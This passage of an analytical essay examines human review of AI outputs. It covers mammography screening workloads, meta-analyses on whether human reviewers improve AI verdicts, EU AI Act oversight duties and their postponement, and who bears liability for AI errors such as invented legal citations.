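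Most importantly for the collapse argument, the caseload was nearly fixed. The number of women of screening age changes slowly, Sweden invites most of them every 18 months to two years, and AI doesn't create more mammograms. A one-time cut of 44% in readings can therefore last. If the number of mammograms grew by 30% a year, radiologists would be back to the original number of readings in a little over two years.

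### Does a person improve the machine's verdict?

Escalation also assumes that a person who sees the machine's verdict will judge better than the machine alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates with new experiments, found that people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments.

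A person who reviews an AI grader's verdicts can be right more often than a person working alone, yet less often than the grader. Suppose the grader gets 90 of 100 verdicts right, and the person alone would get 80. If the person overrules the grader correctly in 5 cases and wrongly in 10, 85 of the final verdicts are right. For yes-or-no verdicts, the reviewer improves on the grader only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. An office could measure this by having experts closely check a sample of the overruled verdicts.

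*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The meta-analysis also found losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in those that involved creating something. Inspection mostly involves making decisions. If these patterns hold, adding a human reviewer will lower accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves, unless reviewers learn when not to overrule the AI.

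*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the average result is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to human learning. That seems plausible. Someone who sees an AI's verdicts for an hour without learning which were wrong has little chance to work out when to trust it. Reviewers at work have longer, but many don't get that feedback either.

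In a more hopeful experiment, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. With help from GPT-4o, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of tasks, compared with 25% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They even improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. But the participants were answering questions, and inspecting a finished output may leave less room for that kind of back-and-forth with the AI.

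In medicine, AI help improved doctors' results in one trial and made little difference in another. Sánchez reports a trial in which AI marked suspicious growths during colonoscopies, and the share of patients in whom doctors found one rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A doctor can easily check a mark on a screen by looking again at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much longer, and a doctor who already has a different diagnosis in mind may stick with it.

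AI help also doesn't always save time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined three studies that measured time and found no overall difference. Doctors' documents got better with AI help, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36%.

Routine use of AI may also weaken the person's judgment. Sánchez cites a study in which the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics adopted AI for other patients. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the model of fading skill in *The Institutional Window* would predict such a fall.

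### What EU law asks of overseers

In some fields the law will require human oversight whether or not it improves the verdicts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

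- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Organisations that use the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

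Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output, with one exception. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. For other systems, Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no detection rate. A company that had people check only flagged outputs could probably comply. It is less clear whether 30 seconds per flag would count as effective oversight.

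The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance may achieve little. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. This matches Mackworth's finding that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk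 systems, on quality management, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records. Until the others appear, companies have little official guidance on how much checking is enough.

### Who answers for the defects that get through

Professionals who sign AI text are already responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by those decisions when questioned.

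Large firms make the same mistake. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the EU forum Futurium, points to Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm whose lawyers also filed citations to nonexistent cases. The post goes much too far in concluding that if lawyers of that calibre can't catch such errors, no human review can. One failure doesn't show how often the firm's reviewers succeed, and an invented case is among the easiest defects to catch, because anyone can look it up.

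The post's more interesting claim is that companies keep a human reviewer to shield themselves from legal liability. In its example, a radiologist signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift and becomes liable for them, although nobody has done the thinking the signature is supposed to represent. The example is invented, but the arithmetic is roughly right, since a thousand mammograms at 30 to 90 seconds each would take 8 to 25 hours to read. This outcome isn't inevitable, as shown by the Swedish trial, where radiologists using AI read fewer mammograms and caught more cancers.

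There is a reasonable case for blaming reviewers for errors they miss when they are able to check more carefully. Blame gives them a strong reason to be careful, and an injured client or patient needs someone to hold responsible. A lawyer who risks a fine, for example, can spend an hour looking up citations before signing. But blame can't make a radiologist read faster, and if it falls on the radiologist instead of the hospital, the hospital has less reason to hire another radiologist.

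Reviewers can lack power as well as time. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the change. Jarmak recommends testing whether a gate works and assigning responsibility only to people who have control.

The company with a million outputs shows how that principle might work. Suppose it gives its reviewers 500 hours for the 59,000 flags, or about 30 seconds each, and a reviewer signs off on the whole batch. The 500 defects the grader missed never reached the reviewer, so blaming the reviewer for them protects no one. The reviewer saw the flagged defects, but had only a sixth of the time needed to judge them. The company chose the grader, the threshold for a flag and the reviewing hours, so it is the one that could have prevented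 most of these errors. If it paid for the full 2,950 hours and let reviewers block what they rejected, it would be much fairer to hold them responsible for careless mistakes on the flags they read.
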